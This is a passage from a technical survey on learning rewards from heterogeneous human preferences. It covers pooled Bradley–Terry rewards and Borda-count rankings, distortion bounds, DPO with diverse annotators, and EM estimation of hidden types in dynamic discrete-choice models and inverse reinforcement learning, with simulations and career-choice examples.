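The pooled reward can match choice frequencies exactly when there are only two options, but with three it usually can't match every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which half the population assigns responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other half assigns 1, 2 and 4. Response $a$ beats $b$ in 26.9% of comparisons, and $b$ beats $c$ in 19.4%. A Bradley–Terry reward that matched both frequencies would predict that $a$ beats $c$ in 8.1% of comparisons, but it actually does so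 in 8.3%. The error is tiny here, but it can be large, as with the circular majorities in the first section.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a pooled reward can't match every pair, it ranks the responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

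The proof needs only the condition for the best fit. Let $q(y')$ be the probability that the study draws $y'$ as the rival response. With unlimited data, setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{y'}q(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}q(y')\,P(y\succ y'),$$

where a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is an increasing function of $\hat r(y)$, and it is the same function for every response. A response therefore has a higher pooled reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the study draws pairs uniformly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to any $q$ from which the study draws both responses independently, and to the reward implicit in DPO.

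If people always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across their individual rankings of all the responses. A person's favorite response gets the same credit from her whether she values it slightly more or far more than the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the pooled reward therefore leaves the grant out, although the students who need it would gain far more from seeing it than the others would lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that strong preferences should always count in full, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

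Borda count can rank a different response first even when the majority agrees with the average reward. In another of their examples, response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Response $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom value $a$ at 0. Response $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The average rewards are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the response with the higher average. But $a$ wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, while $b$ wins 65% because it beats $c$ 90% of the time, so the pooled reward ranks $b$ first.

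A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, so the ranking can change with the choice of pairs. Suppose there are two equally common types. One assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that if the study draws the first two responses equally often, raising the third response's share of draws from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data won't correct this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading a pooled score as a neutral human preference, because the score also reflects the sampling scheme, the model of the answers and the loss function.

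Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a condition under which Borda count and average reward rank responses in the same order. It concerns the difference between a random person's reward for a response, including any taste shock, and the population average for that response. If these differences are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, the two rankings agree, provided the distribution also meets a mild condition that excludes unusual cases. Independence is more plausible for random noise than for types, since someone who likes one detailed response will probably like others. A small number of types cannot meet the assumption, because independent differences on $n$ responses require at least $2^n$ types. The two rankings may still agree when the assumption fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

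### How much average reward pooling can lose

Suppose we train a language model to produce the response with the highest pooled reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the average reward that this choice can lose. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum $\lambda$, measured here in units of the taste shocks. A method's distortion is the worst possible ratio between the average reward of the best response and that of the response the method picks. For the pooled reward, it is at most $c(\lambda)^2$, where

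$$c(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}} .$$

The factor $c(\lambda)$ measures how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. It is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope from 0 to $\lambda$. When rewards span 1 unit, the pooled choice has at least 85% of the best average reward, but this guarantee falls to 16% when they span 5 units. These percentages depend on where zero lies on each person's reward scale, which choices don't reveal.

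Some of this loss is unavoidable if each person answers only once. Suppose one special response is worth 5 units to 1% of people and nothing to anyone else, while every other response is worth about 0.02 units to the remaining 99% and nothing to the 1%. All comparisons then split evenly, so no method can identify the special response from anonymous answers, although its average reward is 2.5 times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues use such a population to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below $c(\lambda)$ when there are many responses.

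Fitting a single reward can add to this unavoidable loss. For large $\lambda$, the minimum distortion is about $\lambda/2$, but the pooled reward's distortion is at least about $\lambda$. Nash learning from human feedback, which fits no reward, reaches the minimum. It looks for a language model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any permitted rival model.

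The penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model can make the pooled reward much worse. Suppose 97% of people assign responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ rewards of 1, 0 and 5, and the other 3% assign 0, 5 and 0. Against $c$, response $b$ wins 3.6% of the time and $a$ wins 3.2%. If 99% of the sampled responses are $c$, the pooled reward ranks $b$ above $a$. Yet people choose $a$ over $b$ 71% of the time, and the average reward is 0.97 for $a$ and 0.15 for $b$.

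This mistake does no harm if the language model can produce $c$, which has the highest pooled reward. But if the reference model almost never produces $c$, training can only favor $a$ or $b$, and it favors $b$. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with $\lambda$. Their construction requires comparisons to concentrate on a response that the reference model rarely produces. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference model.

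### The worst-off type

A designer who cares about the worst-off type needs to know how far the pooled reward is from each type's own reward. For example, if in a single comparison the majority chooses the first response with probability 0.9 and a minority of 20% chooses it with probability 0.2, the pooled frequency is 0.76, which is 0.14 from the majority's probability and 0.56 from the minority's. With two types, each type's distance from the pooled frequency is the difference between the two types' probabilities multiplied by the other type's share, so the smaller type is farther away.

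Chakraborty and colleagues base their impossibility result for a single reward on this observation. They assume rewards that are linear in features, with feature vectors no longer than $D$. For a type $k$ with share $w_k$ and weights $\theta_k$, they show that the pooled weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_k\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_k)}{4D} .$$

With two types, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more than two, $\epsilon$ measures how much farther type $k$'s choices are from those of some type $j$ than any other type's choices are. The result applies to type $k$ when $\epsilon$ is positive. Type $k$ then also loses reward when a language model maximises the pooled reward instead of type $k$'s own. Chakraborty and colleagues call this loss the alignment gap and give a lower bound on it.

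The proof assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the average choice probabilities exactly, which is often impossible with three or more responses. The published bound on the alignment gap is proportional to $\epsilon(1-w_k)$, but the proof supports only a bound proportional to the square of that product. The corrected bound is smaller, since the product is less than 1, but it still grows as the type becomes rarer or more distinctive.

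The word "impossibility" may also overstate the result. The alignment gap compares the pooled model with a model trained for one type alone. If two types want different responses to the same prompt, no single model can be ideal for both, whichever reward it maximises. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the pooled reward is worse than other compromises.

The compromise that Chakraborty and colleagues propose is to choose the language model $\pi$ that maximises

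$$\min_k\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In each round of training, they find the type with the lowest expected reward and update the model in that type's favour. This requires a separate reward for each type, which they estimate with the all-or-nothing version of EM.

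### The case for average reward

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues against this objective and in favour of average reward. Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't affect its choices, so a sensible way of combining the types should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. The ranking by minimum reward can change with the constants. In the example with options A and B, if the reward of B is zero for both types, A is worth 2 to the majority and −4 to the minority. The lowest reward is then −4 under A and 0 under B, so B ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards raises the lowest reward under A to 2 and leaves it at 0 under B, so A ranks higher.

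Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, passes the test. Let $f$ combine the types' rewards for one response into a single number. If the ranking must stay the same for every possible set of constants, the difference in $f$ between two responses can depend only on how much each type's reward differs between them. This makes $f$ additive, and an additive function that is continuous or monotone is linear. Weighting each type by its share gives the average reward, and any other weights would treat people unequally.

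The argument applies only to rules that score each response from its own rewards. It doesn't apply to Chidambaram and colleagues' rule of minimising the largest regret, because the constants cancel when regret is calculated. Average reward also has a weakness, since it needs a common scale that choices don't provide. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* itself treats the choice of objective as partly a social question, and accepts that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

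A designer who accepts average reward as the target cannot learn it from anonymous answers. Suppose everyone prefers one response by 1 unit, so that it wins 73% of comparisons. If one person in ten preferred it by 10 units and the others were indifferent, the average preference would be the same, but the response would win only 55%. If one person in a thousand preferred it by 1,000 units and the others were indifferent, it would win 50.05%. Making the preference rarer and proportionally stronger brings the data as close to coin flips as we like without changing the average. So no fixed number of anonymous answers is enough to learn even which response has the higher average reward.

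Pairs of answers from the same annotator help, because they reveal how much people differ. Let $\Delta_k$ be type $k$'s reward difference between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ its average over people. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\Delta_k)\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_k).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term on the right. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds the second and estimates the variance from how often an annotator would make the same choice twice. In the example with options A and B, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.4 and the variance is 8.6. The first term alone predicts that people choose A 40% of the time, and both terms predict 61%. The true figure is 54%. The correction explains why people can choose A more than half the time despite its lower average reward, but it overshoots because the preferences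 are so strong. The variance estimate relies on a similar approximation and here would give 3.1 instead of 8.6.

Exact recovery is possible if one annotator of every type labels each pair. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types and we keep only the pairs on which all $K$ annotators agree. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{all prefer }y_1)}{P(\text{all prefer }y_2)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k=K\bar\Delta .$$

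Training with DPO on the unanimous labels, with its reward differences multiplied by $K$, therefore yields the language model that is best for the average reward.

But agreement can be very rare. To represent the example's 60/40 split, we need three annotators from the majority and two from the minority, and all five would agree in only 0.19% of cases. When they do agree, they prefer B about 7.4 times as often as A. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 2, and dividing it by the five annotators gives the correct average difference of 0.40 in favour of B.

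A better loss function can't make use of the discarded labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are more than three types, any direct loss that always leads to the right language model must ignore every pair on which the annotators disagree. A loss is direct if it depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give them.

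The limit no longer applies if the designer fits a separate reward model for each type, averages their scores, and uses the averages to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This uses all the data but takes more training and storage. If nobody knows the annotators' types, the designer could fit the separate models with EM, provided the types can be identified from the records.

### Those who remain

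People's earlier choices can determine who is still there to make later ones. Suppose two equally common types of worker decide in every period whether to leave their job. Restless workers leave with probability 0.5 and settled workers with probability 0.1, however long they have been there. In the first period, 30% of workers leave. Most of those who leave are restless, so restless workers make up only 36% of those who remain, and 24% of the remaining workers leave in the second period. In the third period, 19% of those still there leave.

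Each worker's reward for staying is constant, but an analyst who fits one pooled reward would conclude that jobs become more rewarding with time. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a worker who leaves receives nothing now or later. The true reward for staying is then −0.62 per period for restless workers and 0.12 for settled ones. The pooled reward for staying rises from −0.43 in the first period to −0.34 in the second and −0.24 in the third. The analyst might attribute the rise to growing skills or friendships at work.

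Cameron and Taber (1994) explain in *Evaluation and Identification of Semiparametric Maximum Likelihood Models of Dynamic Discrete Choice* that leaving out a lasting trait such as motivation biases the estimated parameters and invalidates policy forecasts based on them. Economists distinguish such lasting differences between people from state dependence, which is a real effect of past choices on present ones. Schooling raises the same difficulty because analysts observe a decision about the next stage only for students who completed the previous one.

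A more flexible reward doesn't solve the problem. If the pooled reward can take any value in each state, it can match the average choice in every state exactly, because the anchor method from the previous section converts any set of nonzero choice probabilities into a reward that produces them. If each worker in the job example has only one job, a record contains only the time of leaving, so the pooled reward matches the whole distribution of records and no statistical test on them could reject it.

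The pooled reward mispredicts how workers with different job histories behave in a second job. Suppose everyone's type stays the same and the second job offers the same rewards as the first. Overall, 30% of workers leave the second job in its first period, as the pooled model predicts. But the rate is 43% among those who left their first job in its first period, and 16% among those who stayed there for at least three periods. The pooled model predicts 30% for both groups because it ignores how long they stayed in their first job.

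The same mistake affects predictions for a new environment. Suppose an employer unexpectedly moves everyone who has stayed for two periods into an equivalent new post, where their time in the job restarts from zero. The pooled model predicts that 30% will leave in the next period, but only 19% will, the same share as without the move, because the workers who remain are mostly settled.

The pooled model also mispredicts how workers respond to a bonus. Suppose the employer adds an unexpected one-off payment worth 1 unit of reward for staying through the first period. The model predicts that 14% will leave in that period and 24% in the second, but the true figures are 15% and 27%. The second-period error is larger because the bonus persuades many restless workers to stay through the first period, and they then leave at their usual rate. These errors would arise even if the analyst knew the right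 anchor, so they add to the ambiguity from reward shaping.

### When pooling is harmless

Pooling does little harm if reward differences are small. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost straight, with $\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac z4$, so averaging choices is nearly the same as averaging rewards. At $z=0.5$ the line gives 0.625 and the curve 0.622, but at $z=2$ the line gives 1 and the curve 0.88. If we divide the preferences in the example with A and B by ten, the majority prefers A by 0.2 and the minority prefers B by 0.4. The pooled reward then puts A below B by 0.038, close to the true average difference of 0.040. Which pairs people compare also matters much less when differences are small, since one reward can match all the pairs almost exactly.

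Even when people differ more widely, the pooled reward ranks two options correctly if people's reward differences between them are spread symmetrically around the average, $\bar\Delta$. Each person whose difference is $\bar\Delta+e$ is then matched by another whose difference is $\bar\Delta-e$, and their probabilities of choosing the first option add up to more than 1 exactly when $\bar\Delta$ is positive. The pooled reward may still misstate how much better the favoured option is. A reversal between two options requires an asymmetric population, such as a majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority that strongly prefers the other.

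Pooling also preserves any preference that all types share. If every type values one response above another, the preferred response is more likely to be chosen over each possible rival, so its Borda count and pooled reward are higher. For example, this result applies to people who differ only in how consistently they choose. It also explains why the pooled walks through the grid world were enough to show that everyone avoids water.

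In choices over time, a pooled reward can adequately forecast how often a population takes each action, provided the environment and the mix of types in each state stay the same. The mix hardly changes if the types behave alike. For example, if the two kinds of worker left with probabilities 0.32 and 0.28, the pooled leaving rate would fall only from 30.0% to 29.9% in the second period and could never fall below 28%.

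## Simulations in which the true types are known

The proofs about hidden types assume unlimited data, but an analyst always has data from a finite number of people. Simulations help show how well an estimator works with finite data. Researchers choose the rewards and the type shares, simulate choices from them, and give the estimator the choices without the types. They repeat this many times and compare the estimates with the values they chose. The average difference is the estimator's bias, and the spread of the estimates shows how far off the estimate from a single data set may be by chance. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates.

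A simulation can show whether a method recovers types that exist, but not whether people come in such types, because the researchers built the types into the data. Most simulations also favour the estimator, because the data come from the model it assumes, including its Gumbel shocks, reward features and number of types. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on human choices, and one that succeeds may still fail when applied to them.

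### Engine replacements with a hidden type

Arcidiacono and Miller tested their EM loop on the engine problem. Each simulated bus belongs to one of two equally likely hidden types. It also has a permanent characteristic, visible to the analyst, that takes one of 101 equally likely values. Every bus starts with zero mileage. In each period, the computer calculates the probability of a replacement, draws the decision at random, and then draws the new mileage. The simulation runs for 30 periods, but the estimators receive only the last 20.

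Because the record starts partway through each bus's life, the type shares have to depend on the first recorded state. Arcidiacono and Miller model the shares as a logistic function of the first recorded mileage and the visible characteristic, and they re-estimate this function in every round of EM.

They fitted the model to the simulated data with the type observed, with the type ignored, and with the type hidden but inferred by EM. They also compared the shortcut based on choice probabilities with maximum likelihood, which solves the whole dynamic problem. Two types, 101 characteristics and 20 periods make 4,040 combinations even before mileage is included. That is too many to estimate choice probabilities from raw counts, so they used a logit model with 36 terms built from mileage, the characteristic, time and type.

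Arcidiacono and Miller report that their algorithms performed well in computing time and precision. An earlier simulation in their 2007 version supports this with a different problem, in which teenagers decide whether to stay in school and, if they stay, whether to use drugs. The teenagers learn how much they enjoy drugs only by trying them, and the analyst never observes that enjoyment. Updating the choice probabilities from the model and updating them from weighted data both gave estimates close to those of full maximum likelihood, with little loss of precision.

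Ignoring the type in the engine problem makes the estimated effect of mileage too small, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose managers care only about the present, and each 10,000 miles lowers the reward for keeping an engine by 1 unit. With a new engine, keeping is better than replacing by 3 units for one type and by 1 unit for the other. We follow equal numbers of both types from a new engine to its first replacement. At zero mileage, 15.8% of managers replace the engine. Among those who still have their first engine, 28.5% replace it after 10,000 miles and 40.9% after 20,000 miles. In a pooled reward that fits these rates, the reward for keeping falls by only 0.75 units over the first 10,000 miles and 0.55 over the second, instead of 1 unit each time.

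Pooling therefore makes mileage look less costly than it is. About half of the first error comes from averaging the two types' logistic curves. The rest comes from selection, as with the restless workers, because managers who dislike old engines replace them early. If the price of a new engine rose, for example, an analyst using the pooled reward would overestimate how long most managers would run their engines.

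In Arcidiacono and Miller's simulation, the fit that ignores the type uses a logit model for the choice probabilities that has only six terms and leaves out time as well as type. The value of a new engine in the simulation depends on how many periods remain, so part of any error in that fit could come from the missing time terms rather than from ignoring the type.

Arcidiacono and Miller also made a harder version in which the cost of replacement changes for all buses at once. Each period's cost term is 0.7 times the previous one plus a random draw with a standard deviation of 0.5. They added a separate term for each period to the logit model, which avoids solving for the value of every possible future path of costs.

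### Markets with changing demand

In a second simulation, Arcidiacono and Miller studied firms that enter and leave local markets. Each market has a visible permanent characteristic and a hidden level of demand that follows a five-state Markov chain. A firm's profit depends on what the other firms do, so they first solved for choice probabilities at which every firm responds optimally to the others. They then simulated each market, starting with no firms, and discarded the first ten periods. The data available to the estimators included which firms were active and a market price that depends on demand and the number of firms.

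Suppose high demand raises the price in a market by 2 and each additional firm lowers it by 1. If high-demand markets always have two more firms than low-demand markets, prices are the same in both. An analyst who can't see demand would wrongly conclude that competition has no effect on prices.

Arcidiacono and Miller compared fits with demand visible, ignored and hidden. For hidden demand, they tried both ways of updating the choice probabilities and the two-stage variant, which estimates the rewards after EM has finished. In the 2007 version's simpler game, with at most two firms in a market and two levels of demand, they found that EM gave precise estimates even of the probabilities that hidden demand would change. Games of this kind may have several sets of mutually consistent choice probabilities. They note that this caused no problems in their 2011 simulation, but real markets could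 follow different sets.

### Accuracy and speed with three types

Chen and colleagues tested their truncated estimator on a larger problem. A firm decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Its reward depends on its productivity, four other conditions that change over time, and whether it was active in the previous period, since entering has a cost. Together these make 15,552 states. Half the firms have high profits and low costs, 30% have low profits and high entry costs, and 20% are in between. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 firms for 20 periods and repeated the simulation 500 times.

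In the first of the two simulated versions, productivity changes independently of the firm's choices, so the model has finite dependence. In the second, being active also raises future productivity, and finite dependence fails. The table gives average computing times for a discount factor of 0.95.

| How each round finds the future values | Seconds with finite dependence | Seconds without it |
|---|---|---|
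| Linear equations, 4 solver steps | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Linear equations, solved fully | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Bellman equation, 4 Newton steps | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Bellman equation, solved fully | 31.1 | 51.3 |

The mean squared error, summed over 21 reward parameters and three shares, was 0.024 with finite dependence and 0.050 without it, whichever method Chen and colleagues used. The typical error in each parameter or share was about 0.03 with finite dependence and 0.05 without it, while the true reward parameters range in size from 0.2 to 3.5. EM therefore recovers the rewards well when there are three distinct types, the reward formula is correct and 100,000 choices are observed. Avoiding the Bellman equation saves most of the computing time without making the estimates noticeably worse.

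The advantage persists when firms are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.9999, fully solving the linear equations took 4.6 seconds with finite dependence, while fully solving the Bellman equation took 38 seconds. A version that made a few simple passes over the Bellman equation in each round did not converge within 100 rounds in any run.

Adusumilli and Eckardt tested temporal-difference estimation in preliminary simulations of the engine problem and report that the method works. They find it substantially faster than existing methods when finite dependence fails, and about as fast when it holds. If the states are discrete, the analyst can gain this speed without losing accuracy by choosing approximating functions that make the estimate numerically identical to that of a standard estimator based on choice probabilities. For continuous states, they propose a correction for errors in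 the estimated choice probabilities. Computing future values faster does not by itself show that the EM extension can recover hidden types.

### Local peaks and swapped labels

EM climbs from its starting values to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. Suppose three equally common types of driver take the toll road on 95%, 75% and 10% of mornings, and we observe each driver for 100 mornings. If an analyst starts two of the fitted types near 10% and the third near 85%, the first two will end up sharing the drivers who rarely use the toll road, and the third will cover everyone else. Making 75 toll trips is so improbable at a rate of 10% that the first two types never get noticeable weight on a driver who does so. Long histories make this problem worse because they push each driver's type probabilities close to 0 or 1.

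In this example, the analyst could find the mistake by running EM from several starting points, because the correct solution has a much higher likelihood. Chen and colleagues used 150 random starts for each model in their study of cola purchases. They also tried a start that first fits a flexible mixture model. For ten types this took about ten hours and did not produce a higher likelihood than the random starts.

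Swapping the labels of two types, along with their rewards and shares, leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with three types has at least six equally good solutions that differ only in the order of the types. This is harmless in a single analysis, but it can distort averages across simulation runs. Suppose two types replace engines at rates of 0.8 and 0.3, and EM recovers both rates exactly in every run but swaps the labels in half of them. The average estimate for each type would be 0.55.

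Researchers therefore have to match the fitted types to the true ones before they calculate errors. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, swapping the two rarer types in one run out of 500 would have raised the mean squared error by 0.07. That is nearly three times the total error they report for the version with finite dependence, so the reported estimates for that version cannot include such a swap.

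Matching is harder if the fitted shares are wrong or the number of fitted types differs from the true number. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, solve this by allowing types to be split. Let $e_{ij}$ be the reward that a person of true type $i$ would lose by behaving in the best way for fitted type $j$. The total error is

$$\min_{m}\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}\,e_{ij},\qquad \sum_j m_{ij}=w_i,\quad \sum_i m_{ij}=\hat w_j,$$

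where $m_{ij}\ge 0$ is the fraction of the population matched from true type $i$ to fitted type $j$, and $w_i$ and $\hat w_j$ are the true and fitted shares. For example, suppose EM recovers two rewards perfectly but estimates their shares as 50% and 50% instead of 60% and 40%. If acting on the wrong reward costs 10 units, a tenth of the population has to accept a bad match, and the error is 1.

### Clustering before EM

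Snoswell and colleagues noticed that EM with random starts often found rewards that explained the demonstrations well but were far from the true ones. Their method, LiMIIRL, instead chooses the starting point by grouping similar demonstrations. It adds up the features along each demonstration, such as the amounts of grass and water that a walker crossed, counting later steps slightly less, and sorts these totals into $K$ clusters with K-means. Each cluster corresponds to a type, and the fraction of demonstrations in it is that type's starting share. The type's starting reward is either the one that best explains the cluster or, more simply, a reward whose weights equal the cluster's average features. Ordinary EM then runs from this starting point, so a demonstration in the wrong cluster can still move to another type.

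Snoswell and colleagues tested this in a grid world with lanes of three kinds of terrain. Each simulated walker has a preferred terrain, where each step has a reward of −1, compared with −10 on the other two. The walker has to reach the far side, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. They generated 100 demonstrations in each of 100 random worlds, and tested the fitted types on 100 new demonstrations. They also fitted rewards with the true types given, to see how much of the error comes from having to infer them.

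| Start | Rounds of EM | Seconds | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, best-fitting rewards | 3.4 | 33 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 22 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True types given | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The grouping error is 0 when the fitted type probabilities match the true ones exactly, and the reward error is the matching cost defined above. Starting from clusters with best-fitting rewards cut the grouping error by about three quarters and the reward error by 45%. The reward error was then almost as low as when the true types were given, so most of what remained comes from the limited data. The difference between the two cluster starts was not statistically significant. These errors are averages over 100 worlds, so they do not show what share of the random starts ended badly.

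The likelihood was a poor guide to these differences. The average negative log-likelihood on new demonstrations, where lower is better, was 20.05 with random starts and 19.65 with clusters and best-fitting rewards, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that many local peaks fit almost equally well but contain very different rewards. The intervals are probably wide partly because the worlds differ, so an analyst who compares several starts on one data set may see a clearer difference in likelihood than appears in these averages.

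Snoswell and colleagues also prove a bound for the start that uses average features. It requires the types' demonstrations to form mostly separate groups. Suppose we score every demonstration by multiplying its features with those of one typical demonstration and adding up the products. Typical demonstrations of the same type must then score higher than all demonstrations of other types by a margin $d$, and they must also lie close together. The clustering may misplace a fraction $\delta$ of each cluster, as long as this is less than half. Under these and some further conditions on unusual demonstrations, the next round of EM changes the type probabilities of an average demonstration by a total of at most

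$$2\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{B+K-1},$$

where $B$ measures how well separated the types are and grows exponentially with $d$. The largest possible total change is 2. With three types and 5% of demonstrations misplaced, the bound is 0.14 if $B$ is 100 but 1.05 if $B$ is 2.

A small bound means that the clustering start is close to a point where EM would stop, but that point may not have the highest likelihood. The start is close to the true grouping only under the theorem's assumption that the clustering is mostly right. This assumption fails if people with different rewards produce similar feature totals, as Snoswell and colleagues found with real taxi routes.

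In further simulations, they increased the chance of random moves so that the groups overlapped more. To their surprise, K-means still gave better results than a clustering method with fractional memberships. Fits started from K-means were still about as accurate as fits given the true types, except when there were many kinds of terrain and therefore many types. The method also handled groups of unequal size and correctly gave rarer types smaller shares.

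### Short histories and similar types

Good starting values can't make up for data that hardly distinguish the types. Suppose there are two equally common types of driver, who take the toll road at rates equally far above and below 50%, and the analyst knows everything except the distance between the two rates. We can then calculate the approximate error in the estimated rates.

| Drivers | Mornings per driver | True rates | Typical error in percentage points |
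|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 80% and 20% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 60% and 40% | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 60% and 40% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% and 40% | 0.7 |

Similar types are much harder to recover. With rates of 60% and 40%, a driver makes the same choice on two mornings 52% of the time, compared with 50% if every driver were indifferent. In about one in ten samples of 1,000 drivers, the observed agreement will fall below 50% by chance, and the best fit will then have two identical types. Longer histories help more than additional drivers. The last two rows of the table both use 10,000 choices, but the error is less than half as large when each driver makes ten choices. Chen and colleagues had favourable conditions, with 20 periods per firm and clearly different types, so their small errors may not carry over to annotators who answer two or three questions each.

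An analyst can also fit the wrong number of types. Fitting too few merges some of the true types, and the merged type has the same bias as a pooled reward. Snoswell and colleagues simulated three true types and varied the number they fitted. The fit to new demonstrations generally got worse as they added types. The grouping error reached a minimum and then rose, whereas the reward error levelled off. Extra types can split a true type into several groups with nearly the same reward, which makes the grouping wrong but barely changes the rewards. Extra types therefore matter more to an analyst who wants to know how many kinds of people there are than to one who only wants to predict their choices.

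## Records of human choices over time

Analysts working with real records of choices can't check the fitted types against the true ones, which are unknown. They can still test whether several types predict choices better than one, and whether using several changes the conclusions about a policy. Economists have done this mostly with careers, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning with routes and students' decisions.

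### The careers of young men

The best-known economic case is *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Wolpin and Keane, 1995), which studies how young American men divide their years between school and work. It uses 11 years of data from a national survey that began in 1979. The 1997 published version follows 1,373 white men from the age of 16. Each year in the model, a man stays at home, attends school, or works in a white-collar job, a blue-collar job or the military.

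The reward for working is the wage, which rises with schooling and with experience in the occupation. The reward for attending school is the value of attending minus tuition for college and graduate school. Each man belongs to one of four types, which differ in five fixed endowments: a skill level for each of the three occupations, a value of attending school and a value of staying at home. A type therefore combines abilities with tastes. All types share the same wage gains from schooling and experience, and the same tuition costs.

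Wolpin and Keane maximised the mixture likelihood directly rather than with EM, so they had to solve the dynamic problem once per type for every trial set of parameters. The softmax formulas don't apply because the yearly shocks follow a normal distribution and can affect several occupations at once. An illness, for instance, may lower a man's skill in both white-collar and blue-collar work. Aguirregabiria and Mira explain that the method computes the values by averaging over simulated shocks, and interpolates between states because there are too many to solve one by one.

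The analyst can't use Arcidiacono and Jones's method of estimating the wages first and the rewards afterwards, because a man in this model knows this year's wage shocks before he picks an occupation, and the data contain his wage only in the occupation he picked. Men with lucky wage draws are therefore overrepresented in every occupation, and correcting for this requires the whole model of choice. The starting point of the records is easier to handle than usual. Everyone begins at 16 with no work experience, so the type shares only have to depend on how much schooling each man already has.

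Leaving out the types would exaggerate the benefit of schooling. Suppose half of all men would earn \$20 an hour without college and the other half \$30, and college adds \$5 for everyone. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second go to college, graduates earn \$33 on average and the others \$22. An analyst who ignored the types would estimate the benefit of college at \$11 an hour, more than twice the true \$5.

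Wolpin and Keane report that their model fits the data on schooling, work, occupations and wages very well, and that it gives reasonable forecasts of later work decisions and wages. The forecasts are stronger evidence than the fit, since a model with many parameters can fit the years used to estimate it and still predict badly. Neither result shows how much the types contribute, because the model also extends the standard theory of human capital in other ways.

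### Lifetime inequality and tuition

In the 1997 estimates, type accounts for about 90% of the variance in expected lifetime utility, the discounted total of rewards over a man's life, and events after age 16 account for the rest. The endowments at 16 also reflect upbringing, earlier schooling and anything else that happened before the records begin, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much inequality is innate.

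The figure also depends on the assumption that shocks are independent from year to year. If lasting differences between people have the same variance as the yearly shocks, type accounts for 98% of the variance in people's average reward over a 40-year career, because independent shocks mostly cancel out. With the same variances but a correlation of 0.9 between each year's shock and the previous one, type would account for only 73%. A model that allows only permanent types and independent shocks will attribute some of these slowly changing differences to type, particularly when the data cover 11 years of a much longer career.

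If most inequality already exists at age 16, help with college comes too late to prevent it. Aguirregabiria and Mira report that even large tuition subsidies did little to change the distribution of income in the study's policy experiments. The subsidies' predicted effect on schooling depends on many estimated parameters, so sampling errors in those parameters also affect it.

A simplified one-off choice shows how types change the forecast. Suppose 30% of young men belong to a type that goes to college with probability 0.95, and the rest go with probability 0.10. Without a subsidy, 35.5% of all young men attend.

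| Effect of a subsidy worth 0.5 units of reward | One pooled reward | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy | 47.6% | 39.9% |
| Recipients who would have attended anyway | 75% | 89% |

As with the toll cut, the pooled reward overestimates the response, here by a factor of nearly three. It also underestimates how much of the money goes to people who would have attended anyway.

### Taxi routes in Porto

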